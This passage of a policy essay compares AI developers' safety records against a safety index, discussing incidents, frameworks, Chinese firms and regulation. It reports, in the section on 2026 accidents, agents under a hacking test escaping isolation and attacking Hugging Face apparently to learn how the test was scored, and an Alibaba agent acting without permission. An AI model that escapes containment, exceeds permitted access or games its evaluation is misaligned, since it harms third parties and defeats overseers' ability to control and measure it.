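These exceptions give some support to the case for an early date, because a careless newcomer with a dangerous model adds its own risk and also lets the incumbents be less careful. But the incumbents wrote the exceptions when only two or three companies were at the frontier, so keeping newcomers out would not restore the old promises.

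### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated for OpenAI and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

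OpenAI paused part of its training and brought in outside investigators, whose findings appeared alongside its own. By November it was monitoring its models in most uses, including every internal use that involved tools, and had restricted their internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. After the first of these changes, further incidents in September led OpenAI to stop training again. Anthropic, which has the best grades in the index, also had accidents.

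The attack on Hugging Face counts against the claim that incumbents are unusually careful. OpenAI had some of the best grades for risk assessment, but its agents carried out the attack during a safety test, and it didn't know for days. Earlier in July, the Future of Life Institute had published its reviewers' warning that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of models they use internally. The index's grades don't reflect the attack, because its evidence ends in early June.

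Counting reported incidents would be an unfair way to compare incumbents with followers. Suppose an incumbent has four serious incidents a year and reports three, while a follower has eight and reports one. The public would see three times as many incidents at the incumbent, although it had half as many. If people punish companies for what they disclose, a developer that publishes a full report may look worse than one that never investigates.

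The leaders also run more capable agents. A weaker model might try the same attack and fail, even if its developer had been no more careful. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, did far worse than the best models at simulated network attacks in the joint British and American tests. As their models improve, the followers will face the same test of their precautions.

A company that comes under attack can report it even if the developer doesn't, so the absence of a known attack of this size by a follower's agents is slightly more informative than the absence of reports about internal failures. But on 16 July Hugging Face couldn't publicly identify the agents' owner by itself, and a developer that never checked its logs might never have come forward. Followers do sometimes disclose such events. Alibaba disclosed that one of its agents had taken actions without permission, and the Future of Life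 Institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

Followers have had other serious failures too. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The leaders don't have a clean record either. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots.

### Would later developers care less or learn more?

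Later developers could be less careful because of selection. People who worry about AI may start early or join the field's first safety-minded companies, while those who arrive once AI is profitable may come mainly for the money. The index fits this explanation well. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. The youngest of the other six, Anthropic, was founded in 2021.

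The companies' age alone doesn't explain the low grades. Anthropic published its first safety framework when it was about two and a half years old, and the three failing companies were around three when the reviewers graded them. But three companies are a small sample, and xAI fits poorly with a theory based on founders' beliefs. Musk had warned about AI for years and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, yet the reviewers found no evidence that his company had a meaningful safety team. xAI's grade fell from D to F in half a year, even though its models had nearly caught up with the leading ones.

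Later developers could also be more careful because they can copy methods that others had to invent. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google published broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. Some companies also adopted filters like those Anthropic had developed to block help with biological weapons. The leading developers continue to copy one another. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines for model behaviour around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compared this change to Anthropic's written constitution for its models.

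Meta is the best example of a follower that has changed. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the index after publishing a fuller framework, testing more and offering rewards for reports of flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. The reviewers noticed a change of attitude after the company replaced some of its leaders. At about the same time, Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best models, which made it more like the incumbents, though it may have done so for commercial reasons.

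Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower overall grade in the summer of 2026 than in December 2025, and only Meta got a higher one. The institute had added indicators on incidents and military use, so part of the decline may reflect a stricter assessment. Still, after half a year of learning, most followers had not visibly narrowed their gap with the leaders.

Companies can copy bad practices too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep. A company that enters in 2035 might inherit better tests, but also an accepted excuse for ignoring the results.

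In China, the evidence of learning is stronger for research and government guidance than for company policy. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included testing models for severe risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds similar to those of Western developers. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the reviewers credited it with some safety research and precautions for models it uses internally. They also credited Alibaba with having a dedicated safety team.

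The reviewers nevertheless criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the Chinese government to deal with the largest risks. This would matter less if the government did so. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 shows that it intends to write national standards for frontier risks, and Chinese companies often follow such standards before they become compulsory.

In the West too, law can make it matter less who the newcomers are. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois has passed a requirement for independent audits. OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. A developer founded in 2030 would face such duties from its first large model, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spent years without them. But requiring a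 framework doesn't make it strict, and today's leaders will be among the companies lobbying over the next set of rules. OpenAI opposed California's law before it passed, and the reviewers described OpenAI and Google as more hostile to safety regulation than Anthropic.
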